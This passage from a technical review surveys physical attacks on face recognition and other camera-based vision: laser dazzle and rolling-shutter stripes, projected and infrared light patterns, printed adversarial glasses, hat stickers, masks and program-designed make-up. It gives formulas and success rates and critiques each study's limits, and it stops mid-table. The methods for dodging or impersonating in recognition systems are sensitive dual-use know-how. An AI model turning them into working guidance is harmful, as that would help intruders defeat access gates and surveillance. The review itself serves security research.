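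A hand-held pointer has more than enough power to blind a camera from across a street, whatever recognition model is in use. The laser in the glasses has to stay below the level at which the face disappears, within a band that may cover a tenth of its range and differs for each wearer. But the glasses leave the hands free and can produce a false match, which blinding the camera cannot. They offer little to a protester who wants to avoid street cameras and are more of a concern to whoever runs an unattended gate.

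### Stripes from a flickering laser

A flickering laser can also leave part of the picture intact. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) used this to attack cameras with a rolling shutter, which record the flicker as stripes.

The height of a stripe follows from the timing. If the flash lasts $t_{on}$, each row collects light for $t_{exp}$, and a new row starts every $t_{row}$, then the number of rows that receive some of the flash is about

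$$N \approx \frac{t_{on} + t_{exp}}{t_{row}}$$

One of the cameras in the study, a dome-shaped Axis surveillance camera, starts a new row every 18.5 microseconds. Outdoors, it set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one. A very short flash would light up about two rows in sunshine and eleven under cloud. With an exposure of 10,000 microseconds after dark, the same flash would spread over about 540 rows, half the height of a full-HD picture. Köhler and colleagues list this as a limitation, because they found that many narrow stripes did more harm than a few broad ones. In the dark, the stripes merge and the attack becomes much like ordinary dazzle.

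Each flash in a frame produces one stripe, unless it falls on rows the camera does not use. If the flashes aren't exactly synchronized with the frames, the stripes drift up or down the picture. To place a stripe over a particular face, an attacker would need to know exactly when each row begins, which normally isn't possible without access to the video.

The physical effect carried over well between cameras. Köhler and colleagues pointed eight cameras at a printed picture of a busy road junction. The laser produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras, from cheap home cameras to the Axis dome and an iPhone 7, but failed on the eighth, which exposes all its rows at once. On the two cameras they studied in more detail, the measured stripe heights closely matched their timing model's predictions.

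The main results on recognition software come from simulations. The researchers recorded stripes in a closed, nearly dark space, using a 1.8-watt blue laser, 360 times the US limit for pointers. They then added the stripes to frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. They ran two standard object detectors on these frames to detect objects such as people, cars and traffic lights. An object counted as hidden if the detector no longer drew a box that overlapped the original one by more than half.

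At the longest exposure tested, 200 microseconds, the strongest pattern hid up to 90% of objects from SSD, a detector built for speed, and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN, which is slower and more accurate. However, the abstract lists the maximum as 75%. According to the timing formula, the strongest pattern's stripes were about 40 rows high and repeated every 72 rows, so the laser reached more than half the picture.

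Köhler and colleagues show that stripes can make a detector miss a whole person, but they report no success rates for detecting or recognizing faces, which are different tasks. They found small objects especially vulnerable, so a distant face in a street scene may be easier to hide than one that fills the frame at a gate. But drifting stripes leave different parts of the face clear from one frame to the next, so some frames may still produce a match.

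### Stripes compared with blinding

An attacker might prefer stripes to blinding because an operator is less likely to notice them. If a camera suddenly records only white, it is obviously under attack, and a monitoring program can raise an alarm. To compare the two attacks, Köhler and colleagues took pairs of consecutive frames from 100 driving videos and altered the second frame with either stripes or simulated blinding. They used three standard formulas for image similarity to measure how much it differed from the first.

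With one formula, and the alarm set so that normal frames never triggered it, the program detected 100% of the blinding attacks but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. The gap was smaller across all alarm settings, and the formulas still detected stripes better than guessing would. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.99 and 1 for blinding and between 0.61 and 0.81 for two stripe patterns.

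The 6.55% alarm rate was measured at an exposure of 32 microseconds, while the 90% figure for hidden objects comes from 200 microseconds. At the shorter exposure, the sensor absorbs less of the laser light, so the stripes are fainter and hide fewer objects. The two figures therefore don't show that a laser can hide 90% of objects while triggering an alarm only 6.55% of the time.

The stripes were probably also harder to notice because the video was filmed from a moving car, so the scene changed in every frame. They would stand out much more in video from a fixed camera in a quiet corridor, where the picture barely changes from one frame to the next.

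### Laser attacks on other vision systems

Most research on laser attacks concerns objects and road scenes. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) shone 5 mW pointers across objects instead of into the camera, so a coloured line appeared in the picture. A search program chose the line's colour, position and width, using the classifier's confidence in the right answer as feedback. In simulation, this fooled ResNet50, a common image classifier, on 95.1% of 1,000 pictures, after an average of 834 queries. The physical attack succeeded in every indoor test and in 77.43% of outdoor tests. The indoor tests used a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign against a black background.

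Other researchers used the camera's rolling shutter. Sayles (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit the scene with flickering LEDs, which requires much more light than aiming a light at the lens. *Rolling Colors* describes a coloured laser stripe placed over a traffic light in the camera's picture. At best, the stripe made a recognition system mistake green for red in 86.25% of attempts and red for green in 30%. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, put a pulsed 5 mW laser next to a coffee mug, facing a laptop camera. ResNet50 misidentified the mug in 85% of 254 trials. Stein and Stern calculated that people more than about 5° to the side of the beam would not notice the pulses. However, the room was dark, and the mug was the only object they tested physically.

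High success rates with mugs and traffic lights are weak evidence that laser attacks will work on faces. Wang and colleagues argue that object recognition depends heavily on colour and shape, and that face-recognition models are less sensitive to changes in either. An impersonator also has to keep the light weak enough for the software to find and align the face. Someone attacking an object classifier doesn't have that limit, and any wrong answer will do.

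More recent research has mostly moved away from shining lasers at face-recognition cameras. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a long-range laser to trigger a printed pattern that confuses a vehicle's camera. *Omni-Angle Assault* describes an attack on face recognition that uses ultraviolet emitters on a hat. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes an attack that exploits high-dynamic-range photography, in which a camera combines several exposures into one picture. Pulsed light makes those exposures inconsistent with each other, so the attack does not depend on lasting saturation or a rolling shutter.

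Two other studies alter the recorded face without a laser. *Ghost Attack* (2026) places a reflected image between the camera and the person, using an old theatre illusion called Pepper's ghost, and reports high success against five open-source face-recognition models. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) disturbs a phone camera with electromagnetic signals. It used photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, which makes the test easy to repeat but leaves out the movement and changing light of a real person in front of a camera.

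## Light projected onto the face

An attacker can also shine light onto a face instead of into the camera lens. This doesn't require keeping a narrow beam on a small opening, and it affects the image from every camera with a view of the face. A projector sets the colour of each pixel separately, so it gives far more control than the laser glasses, whose wearer could adjust little besides the power. But skin and the camera both alter the projected pattern before it reaches the recognition model.

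### Why the recorded pattern differs from the computed one

The attacker usually computes the pattern on a photograph of their own face. The projector then has to make the camera record the same change. For light of one colour, the brightness that the camera receives from a point on the skin is roughly

$$I = \rho\,(A + P\cos\theta)$$

Here ρ is the share of light that the skin reflects, *A* is the ambient light at that point, *P* is the projected light, and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the skin.

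A projector can only add light, so it can brighten a cheek but can't make it darker than it is under the room light. A digitally computed pattern may require darkening as well. *SPAA* (2020), a study of patterns projected onto objects, gives such physical limits as one reason the camera's picture may not match the digital version.

Skin that reflects half as much light needs twice the projected light for the same change in pixel value. Skin also reflects red better than blue, so a grey pattern appears tinted. Where the beam strikes at 60° from head-on, as it might on the side of the nose, the skin receives half as much light, and skin in the nose's shadow receives none. The camera and projector are also in different positions, so the face's curves distort the pattern in the camera's image.

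Projectors and cameras also introduce errors. A projector's output is usually close to $u^\gamma$, where $u$ is the brightness sent to it on a scale from 0 to 1. With a typical γ of 2.2, a setting of 0.5 produces about 22% of full brightness. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* that a different curve fitted their projectors better, so even the form of the correction depends on the device. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) projected patterns onto objects and reported in *Optical Adversarial Attack* that conventionally computed attacks do not work without calibration for the projector and camera.

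The camera then corrects colours, reduces noise and compresses the picture, which can remove fine detail. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in images, reports that patterns computed without a model of this processing become much less effective.

### Calibration in principle

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, divide calibration into position and colour. For position, software or a person marks the same facial landmarks in the camera's view and the projector's view, then calculates how to move the pattern so that it lands in the right place. For colour, the projector displays known colours and the camera photographs them. If *G* stands for what the projector does to a colour and *C* for what the camera does, the correction Υ has to undo both:

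$$\Upsilon = (C \circ G)^{-1}$$

This assumes that the camera's response to two lights together equals the sum of its responses to each, which stops being true as pixels approach saturation. Nguyen and colleagues also projected their test colours onto a white background, so the correction doesn't account for skin colour.

The pattern also has to keep working when the person moves. The usual approach is to compute one pattern δ for many shifted, turned and resized copies of the face:

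$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i w_i\,L\big(T_i(x)+\delta,\ y\big)$$

$T_i(x)$ is one altered copy, $w_i$ is its weight, and *L* measures how far the copy's embedding is from that of the target *y*. Evaluating every copy at each step takes a lot of computing. Nguyen and colleagues instead average the copies into a single picture first, then compute the pattern for that average and the original together. This method is less exact, but fast enough for an attacker to switch targets on the spot.

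### Infrared lamps on a cap

The earliest of these face attacks, *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018), used a few infrared LEDs instead of a projector. The LEDs sat on the peak of a cap and pointed at the wearer's face. People nearby cannot see the light, but a camera that admits infrared records it as purple spots, because its blue-sensitive pixels respond most and its green-sensitive ones least.

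The simplest method floods the face with infrared light. One experimenter wore a cap that did this in front of a camera for five seconds, turning his head as far as he could, and the software found no face in any frame. Zhou and colleagues call this dodging with a 100% success rate, but the figure comes from a single clip of one person. In this report, the result counts as a detection failure.

The impersonation attack modelled each lamp's light as a round spot that fades towards its edge. A program searched for the settings that brought the wearer's embedding closest to a chosen person's. It could adjust the position, size and brightness of up to five spots, plus their overall strength, for a total of 21 numbers.

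The headline success rate of over 70% comes from this search, which used photographs of three volunteers, with no light projected onto anyone's face. The targets were people from the LFW collection. In the version of FaceNet used, two faces matched when the distance between their embeddings was below 1.242. A smaller distance means a closer resemblance.

| Distance before the attack | Targets for which the search found a workable pattern |
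|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 73–76% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 47–48% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 14–19% |

On average, the spots reduced the distance by about 0.23, so success depended mostly on how similar the two faces were initially. The search excluded anyone whose distance was greater than 1.7.

In the physical test, one experimenter tried to pass for four people whose faces were already within a distance of 1.4 of his. A calibration tool photographed his face with the lamps off and on, subtracted one photo from the other, and showed how far each spot was from its planned position, size and brightness. He then made final adjustments by hand while watching the distance to the target. All four attempts ended below the threshold, though in one case the calibration tool alone was not enough.

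In the experiment, the attacker had up to ten minutes for each target and could see the model's output throughout. An attacker at a locked gate would have to prepare everything beforehand on a copy of the same model, and the cap would have to stay in place. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes later work by Frearson and colleagues, who used a search algorithm to choose the positions of light spots on the attacker's face.

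### A projector and a webcam

A projector can cast patterns more complex than a few round spots. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 50 people and used an ordinary projector and a webcam in a room with fixed lighting. They attacked two open-source models, FaceNet and SphereFace, with full knowledge of both. They also attacked a commercial system with patterns computed on FaceNet.

| Test | People | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
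|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for the actor Rowan Atkinson | 25 | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Pass for one of three other famous people | 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | – |
| Pass for the five most similar people in LFW | 10 | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | – |
| Avoid recognition | 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The match threshold was strict, allowing a false match in only one in 10,000 comparisons between different people. However, each attempt lasted about 30 seconds, and a single matching frame counted as success. This is a reasonable test of impersonation at a gate that keeps checking frames until one matches.

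The results for avoiding recognition are harder to interpret. The paper does not define success separately for them, so it is unclear whether a single unrecognised frame was enough. It also does not report a test with plain bright light, so glare may account for some of the successes.

People using the projector impersonated Rowan Atkinson about as successfully as their own closest lookalikes in LFW. With the infrared cap, success depended largely on how close the wearer's face was to the target's before the attack. The difference is probably due to the projector's much wider range of possible light patterns, although the groups were small and the two studies used different thresholds.

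Nguyen and colleagues attribute failures to strong room light, a badly focused projector, a head turned too far, and projected light that covered so much of the face that the detector missed it. They present the work as a feasibility study and did not systematically test other thresholds or surroundings.

### Room lights that flicker too fast to see

A projected pattern is obvious to anyone standing nearby. A 2019 attack called VLA hid its pattern by alternating it with a second image that cancels it to the eye. Above about 25 changes a second, people see only a blend of the two. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used a room's LED lamp instead of a projector. The lamp flickered too quickly for people to notice, but a camera's rolling shutter recorded the flicker as stripes across the face.

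If $x(i,j)$ is the face's normal brightness at row *i* and column *j*, the camera records

$$x_{adv}(i,j) = x(i,j)\cdot k\int_{t_i}^{t_i+t_e} l(t)\,dt$$

Row *i* starts collecting light at time $t_i$ and continues for the exposure time $t_e$. The lamp's brightness is *l*, and *k* is a constant for the camera. The integral is the total light that falls during the row's exposure.

Wide dark stripes interrupted the pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. In tests with three volunteers, MTCNN and RetinaFace missed every face. Dlib, which uses an older method, missed at least 92%.

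Narrow stripes left the face detectable but caused false matches. Two people photographed under the flickering lamp matched each other because both pictures contained the same stripes. The paper calls this dodging, a term that has a different meaning elsewhere in the literature. At one flicker rate, Dlib, FaceNet and ArcFace made this mistake in every test. At a faster rate, ArcFace made it only 69% of the time.

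Such a false match can let an intruder in only if the legitimate user's stored photograph also contains stripes. Fang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls the lamp when the system enrols people. This assumption might fit a dishonest installer, but it rules out most outsiders. To cause a detection failure, the attacker needs to control the lamp only during the attack.

Exposure time is a bigger obstacle. The test camera, a phone held 18 to 28 cm from the face, exposed each row for only 1/4000 of a second, which is very short for an indoor picture. If a lamp flashes 1,000 times a second and is on half the time, some rows at that exposure receive light throughout and others receive none. At 1/100 of a second, which is more normal indoors, every row receives exactly ten flashes' worth of light and the stripes vanish. A camera with automatic exposure might therefore defeat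 the attack without being designed to.

Fang and colleagues say the attack still worked with window light and other lamps present, but they give no success rates for those conditions.

### Patterns that survive a cheap projector

By 2025, researchers had moved from correcting the projector's errors to computing patterns that tolerate them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, found that they could not calibrate colour accurately with a small portable projector. The projector displayed fewer pixels than its input contained, its colours were poor, and the camera recorded moiré, a pattern of false bands that appears when the pixels of the projected image don't line up with those of the sensor.

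Their program therefore avoids fine detail. It works in grey, keeps neighbouring pixels similar, stays within the range where the projector responds predictably, and adds simulated moiré while computing the pattern. It also fits one pattern to five photographs of the attacker taken from slightly different angles, so exact alignment matters less.

Jiang and colleagues tested five dummy heads and masks, then five real people, in an office with fixed lighting. Each wearer of the light tried to match a randomly chosen person. These are the average similarity scores for the real people when the attacker knew the model:

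| Model | Match threshold | Score in the computer | Score in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MobileFace | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FaceNet | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Across all the tests, including those on models the pattern was not made for, scores were about 14% lower in photographs than in digital tests. The success rate was nearly 100% when counting the best of three photographs, but the thresholds were low. The average attempt on ArcFace would have failed at 0.72, the ArcFace threshold in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*.

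The adaptations contributed less than these results suggest. On one plastic head with one target, the unadapted method scored 0.69 on ArcFace in front of the camera. The resolution changes raised that to 0.71 and the colour changes to 0.74. The unadapted method would have easily passed the study's threshold, so the extra margin matters mainly against stricter systems.

*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) models the physics in more detail. The method computes a pattern fitted to the three-dimensional shape of the face. It predicts the colour of each lit point by combining the spectra of the projector and sunlight with a reflectance curve for skin (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker*). A neural network then simulates the camera's processing, with adjustable settings such as contrast and noise reduction.

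The skin curve describes Asian skin, so the predicted colours would be less accurate for many other people. The colour calculation also uses standard curves for human vision, which differ from a camera sensor's response. The camera network was trained on 2,270 pairs of images made with a software simulator, so its accuracy for a real camera depends on how closely that camera resembles the simulation.

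Alignment is simpler than in the earlier work because the computed pattern contains eyebrows, eyes and a nose, which the attacker lines up with their own. Liu and colleagues found calibration problems negligible in 50 physical tests, but this result does not show how often the attack succeeded. They also asked 30 people to compare the attack's stealthiness with that of two others. The participants judged pictures, however, and someone standing next to a person lit by a projector might judge it differently.

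In their survey, Wei and colleagues credit ProjAttacker, along with a 3D-printed mask, with closing the gap between computed and recorded patterns. Their assessment is not fully independent, since the survey and ProjAttacker appear to share an author, Hui Wei.

*Ghost Attack*, the 2026 method based on a theatre illusion, avoids the problem of skin reflectance because its image reaches the camera from a reflecting surface in front of the face. This surface has to stay between the person and the camera, so the method loses the projector's main physical advantage of keeping the space in front of the face clear. *Ghost Attack* comes with test images representing 100 identities, which other researchers can use to check their systems.

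### Attacks on 3D face recognition

Some systems measure the shape of a face as well as its appearance. In one method, called structured light, a projector casts stripes onto the face and a camera views them from the side. The stripes shift sideways where the face is nearer or further away, and software calculates depth from the shift. An attacker who disturbs the stripes can therefore change the measured shape without touching the face.

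A common version projects *N* sets of stripes one after another, each slightly shifted. From the brightness values $I_0$ to $I_{N-1}$ that a pixel records, the software calculates the pixel's position within a stripe, known as its phase:

$$\varphi = \arctan\frac{\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I_n \sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I_n \cos(2\pi n/N)}$$

Suppose a pixel records brightness values of 150, 100, 50 and 100 in four pictures of the projected stripes. The software calculates the phase, which is the pixel's position within a stripe, as the angle whose tangent is the second value minus the fourth, divided by the first minus the third. Here that is 0/100, so the phase is 0°. If an attacker adds 50 units of light to the second picture only, the fraction becomes 50/100 and the phase about 27°. The software then matches the pixel to the wrong part of the stripe and places that point of the face too near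 or too far away.

Steady extra light adds the same amount to all four pictures, so it cancels out of both sums. Li and colleagues therefore designed two attacks. The first alters the stripes cast by the system's own projector, which requires control of that projector. The second adds light from another projector and targets systems in which a neural network estimates depth from a single striped picture, where the added light does not cancel out.

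They tried both on ten people, using a measuring system they built, with the camera about 1.5 m from the face. In each case, 90% of untargeted and 40% of targeted attacks succeeded. The higher figures in the paper's introduction, 95% and 47%, are averages from simulations.

Ten people are too few for precise success rates. Untargeted attacks were also easier than they would be at a real gate, because the recognition models were classifiers that always chose someone from a fixed set of people, with no match threshold and no option to reject a face as unknown. The paper mentions Apple's Face ID as an example of structured light but reports no attack on it. It suggests that the method could extend to infrared scanners, but this has not been shown.

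### Daylight, bystanders and eye safety

Daylight is the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose a small projector spreads 100 lumens over 0.1 square metres, enough to cover a head and some space around it. It adds 1,000 lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. In an office lit at 500 lux, skin fully lit by the projector becomes three times as bright as unlit skin. In direct sun, at around 100,000 lux, the same projector adds only 1%, and the pattern nearly disappears. These are round figures, but a projector would have to be many times stronger for the pattern to show clearly in direct sun.

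More light also increases the risk to the user. Zhou and colleagues estimated that their infrared lamps delivered up to 2,100 watts per square metre to the skin, about 50% more than sunlight. For this reason, they limited the physical tests to case studies, and their experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. They suggest more or stronger lamps for outdoor use, which would increase the exposure further. Infrared is also easy to underestimate because people can't see it, so they don't blink or look away. The 2020 and January 2025 projector studies do not report how much light reached their subjects' eyes, although a projector aimed at the face also shines into the eyes.

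*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes visible projection as far from stealthy and uses infrared patterns instead, but it tested them on traffic signs. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues proposed an infrared projector for faces. Such a device would project finely controlled patterns that nobody nearby could see, though an operator watching the camera's picture might still notice the spots.

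Fang and colleagues say an infrared-cut filter easily removes the spots. But Zhou and colleagues checked the phones and laptops around them, including an iPhone 6s, and found that every camera was sensitive to infrared. Both claims can be true, because a filter may let through enough light to show a bright lamp but too little to change how a face appears on camera. The cap is most likely to work on a security camera at night, when the filter is moved aside.

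A projector is also hard to use while moving. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), which surveys earlier attacks before proposing its own, notes that recent physical methods often need equipment or a pattern computed for one person. Someone facing a phone or an unattended gate could set up a small projector and stand still, but a pedestrian would need one that stayed in front of their face and followed every movement.

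Several cameras make this harder, because a pattern prepared for one angle may fail from another. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) computes a single pattern for an object from 18 camera positions, then tests it from 20 randomly chosen ones. It reports higher success rates than earlier projector methods. Unlike an object on a table, a face moves and changes shape under the light as the person turns, talks or changes expression.

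## Computed patterns worn on the face

Unlike a projected pattern, a printed one moves with the wearer and doesn't fade in sunlight, because it reflects the available light as skin does. It can also darken part of the face, which a projector can't do. But it usually covers only part of the face, bystanders can often see it, and its colours are limited to those a printer can produce.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) that a pattern worn on the face needs large colour changes to survive printing. When they altered every pixel of a face image digitally, they fooled the recognition model every time with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern altered each pixel by 22.9 levels on average, which would mask such a small change. They therefore allowed large colour changes but restricted them to a pair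 of glasses frames covering about 6.5% of the aligned face image.

### The objective

Most of these attacks search for a pattern *p* with some version of the same formula. For dodging, it is

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[S\big(f(x_{t,p}),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda_1\,TV(p)+\lambda_2\,NPS(p)$$

Here *x* is a photograph of the wearer and $x_{t,p}$ is the same photograph with the pattern added, after a random change *t*. As before, *f* is the recognition model, *S* is cosine similarity and *y* is the wearer's embedding on file. For impersonation, *y* is the target's embedding and the first term has a minus sign, so the program raises the similarity instead of lowering it.

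$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many photographs and random changes in position, size or brightness, much like the altered copies of the face in the projector studies. Researchers call this technique expectation over transformation.

*TV*, for total variation, penalises rough texture:

$$TV(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in brightness between the pixel at row *i* and column *j* and the pixel below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 adds nothing if both neighbours are also at 0.5, and about 0.57 if both are at 0.9. Cameras tend to lose sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so they capture smooth patterns more accurately. Smooth patterns also look more like ordinary objects.

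*NPS*, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't make:

$$NPS(p)=\sum_{i,j}\ \prod_{c\in C}|p_{i,j}-c|$$

*C* is a set of printable colours. The formula multiplies together a pixel's distances from each of these colours, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them. Sharif and colleagues found their set by printing a colour chart and photographing it.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the penalties count. Weights that are too high produce a smooth, printable pattern that has little effect on recognition, while weights that are too low may produce one that works only on a computer.

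### One round of the computation

Sharif and colleagues started with frames in a single colour, such as yellow. In each round, their program placed the frames, slightly shifted and rotated, on about 30 photographs of the wearer. It then ran the recognition model on the resulting images and calculated how a small colour change at each pixel of the frames would affect the score.

If more red at one pixel would lower the similarity in most of the photographs and raise it slightly in a few, the first term pushes the pixel towards red, because more red helps on average. If the pixel's neighbours are much less red, the smoothness term pushes it back a little. If the printer can't produce the new shade, the printability term pushes the pixel towards one that it can. The program adds up these effects, changes every pixel by a small step and begins the next round. The full computation took up to 300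 rounds, or more than four hours on a laptop of the time.

### Results with printed glasses

Three of the paper's authors wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The attack was white-box. The recognition models were classifiers, which give each enrolled person a probability and pick the person with the highest one. The program therefore used this probability in place of the similarity *S*. One classifier had 10 people enrolled and the other 143, including the three wearers.

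| Wearer | People enrolled | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of images. In the last column, an attempt counted as a success only if the target's probability was above 0.85 for the smaller classifier or 0.90 for the larger one. Dodging meant that the classifier identified the person as somebody else.

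Wearer C never fooled the smaller classifier when trying to dodge with the normal frames, so his results against it required larger ones that covered 10% of the image. He was the only person in the classifier's training photographs who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate glasses with him.

### Why a larger area helps

For small changes, the effect of a pattern on the similarity score is roughly a sum over its pixels:

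$$\Delta S\approx\sum_{i} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change at pixel *i*, and $g_i$ is how much the score moves per unit of change there. Each additional pixel lets the attacker move the score a little further. The image was 224 pixels square, so enlarging the frames from 6.5% to 10% of the image raised the number of pixels they covered from about 3,260 to 5,020. If all pixels mattered equally, the possible effect would grow by 54%.

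Random printing errors partly cancel out, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, or by 24% in this case. The errors therefore affect a larger pattern proportionally less, and a larger pattern also hides more of the real face. The calculation is only a guide, because real patterns make large changes and some parts of the face matter more than others.

Strong colours can partly make up for a small area. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations of an attack that could change each pixel of the frames by at most 12% of the full range. Dodging succeeded in 37% to 85% of attempts, depending on the model, and impersonation in 3% to 13%. Without this limit, the same researchers' 2016 method succeeded in 100% of dodging attempts and at least 88% of impersonation attempts.

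### Glasses modelled on real designs

The main change in 2019 was a neural network that generated whole eyeglass-frame designs. A second network learned to tell these designs from real ones, and the generator learned to fool both that network and the face-recognition model. This pushed the patterns towards designs that people might buy.

The same three people tested the new frames against four models while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. The difference was largest for wearer C, for whom the old method failed completely on three models and worked in 36% of video frames on the fourth. The new method worked in at least 81% of video frames on each model.

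The average impersonation success rate rose from 31% to about 68%, but the second figure excludes targets that proved too difficult. The researchers replaced those targets at random and tried 22 to get 12 reported results. Counting only matches above each model's confidence threshold lowers the average to 37%.

The researchers also varied the room light between about 110 and 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. Dodging still succeeded in 96% of frames. This depended on accounting for how light affects the printed colours when computing the pattern. When they left this out for wearer C, his average dodging success fell from 88% to 40%.

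To test how suspicious the frames looked, Sharif and colleagues showed designs to 301 people and asked whether each was real or computer-generated. Participants marked 61% of the real designs as real, compared with 45% of the new ones made for printing and 34% of the old ones. But they judged flat pictures of the frames, and strange glasses might attract more attention on a person's face.

One design can also work for several people. After training on photographs of 100 people, the generator produced ten frames. In a digital-only test, at least one of the ten worked for each person in 92% to 94% of cases among people it had not trained on. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for measuring the robustness of face recognition, uses the glasses attack to represent physical attacks and tests individual and shared patterns separately.

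### A sticker on a hat

A hat leaves the eyes, nose and mouth uncovered, so a pattern on it has to work from the edge of the face. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked ArcFace by putting a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a knitted hat, again with full knowledge of the model.

A flat sticker bends when it goes on a hat. The program therefore curves the picture of the sticker along a parabola,

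$$z=a\,x^2$$

where *x* is the distance from the sticker's centre line, *z* is how far that point bends backwards, and *a* sets the strength of the curve. It keeps the length of the paper constant, tilts the sticker to match the hat, and varies both the curve and the tilt slightly during the computation. It adds the sticker to a large photograph before shrinking the picture to ArcFace's 112 by 112 pixels, because shrinking mixes colours at the sticker's edges with those around it.

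The sticker worked better the lower it sat, so participants pulled the hat down to their eyes. The patterns often looked like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko suggest that the program was drawing eyebrows, which matter greatly for recognising faces, on the only area it could change.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 tried the stickers under fixed conditions. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's own record by more than 0.5, compared with the same hat without it. The two smaller drops were both for children under 10, whose similarity started lower. Only one person scored above 0.2 with the sticker, so at least nine of the ten would have escaped a match at the 0.35 threshold in *City Sentinel*. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because suitable thresholds for ArcFace vary widely, from 0.328 to 0.823 in one benchmark.

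They also dropped the printability term, which made no difference in their experiments. However, Sharif and colleagues found in 2019 that less printable colours significantly reduced the success of the glasses, and they attributed most failed impersonations to pixels close to pure black or white. The term may matter more for impersonation, which has to move the embedding to a particular place, but the studies also used different models and patterns.

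### Masks, stickers and 3D meshes

Printed face masks cover much more of the face than glasses. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues describe AdvMask, a single mask pattern that many people can use to dodge recognition. Its program maps points in a photograph to points on a three-dimensional face, so that the digital mask bends around the nose and cheeks. It also varies the mask's colour and position and computes the pattern on several recognition models at once.

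Wang and colleagues consider masks better suited to dodging than to impersonation. A mask hides the nose and mouth, which makes the wearer harder to recognise but leaves less of the face to alter to resemble someone else's. Some designs still aim at impersonation, including SASMask, which hides the computed changes inside a decorative style. Because a plain mask also hides the nose and mouth, a fair test has to measure how much the computed pattern adds.

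Stickers on the skin are smaller, but the program can choose their position as well as their pattern. One method, RHDE, moves ordinary stickers around the face until recognition fails, without changing their pattern. The attacker prints nothing, so there are no printing errors. The successful positions clustered in certain regions of the face. Another method uses only grey patterns to reduce colour errors, and a third, PadvFace, simulates the colour changes caused by printing and photographing a sticker.

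A flat pattern can't fully show how an object worn on a face will look from the side. Some researchers therefore use a mesh, a three-dimensional surface made of many small connected pieces, and wrap the pattern around it as a texture. The program can then draw the face from several angles and under different lighting during the computation. AT3D changes both the shape and the texture of such a mesh to impersonate someone. The attacker then has to make the physical object, for instance with a 3D printer, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers have criticised 3D-printed patches as highly conspicuous.

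The survey compares these methods mainly by technique and gives no success rates or participant numbers, so it does not show whether a larger mask or a more detailed mesh works better in practice than glasses.

### Make-up chosen by a program

A computed pattern can also guide ordinary make-up, with a recognition model determining where the colour goes, unlike face paint designed by eye. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues began with a photograph of the participant and a heatmap of the facial areas that most affected the model's decision. They added digital make-up to the most important area, tested the result and repeated this until the model no longer recognised the participant. A make-up artist then copied the design onto the participant's face.

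The make-up was limited to everyday techniques and colours, such as brown contouring, lipstick, eyeshadow and reshaped eyebrows. This limit replaced the smoothness and printability terms, since a person can't reproduce individual pixels with a brush. Stopping as soon as recognition failed also kept the make-up light.

Ten men and ten women took part, in a corridor with two cameras that had different angles and lighting. The researchers designed the make-up on FaceNet and tested it on ArcFace. They counted only frames in which the software detected a face:

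| Make-up | Frames in which the system recognised the person |
|---|---|
| None | 47.57% |
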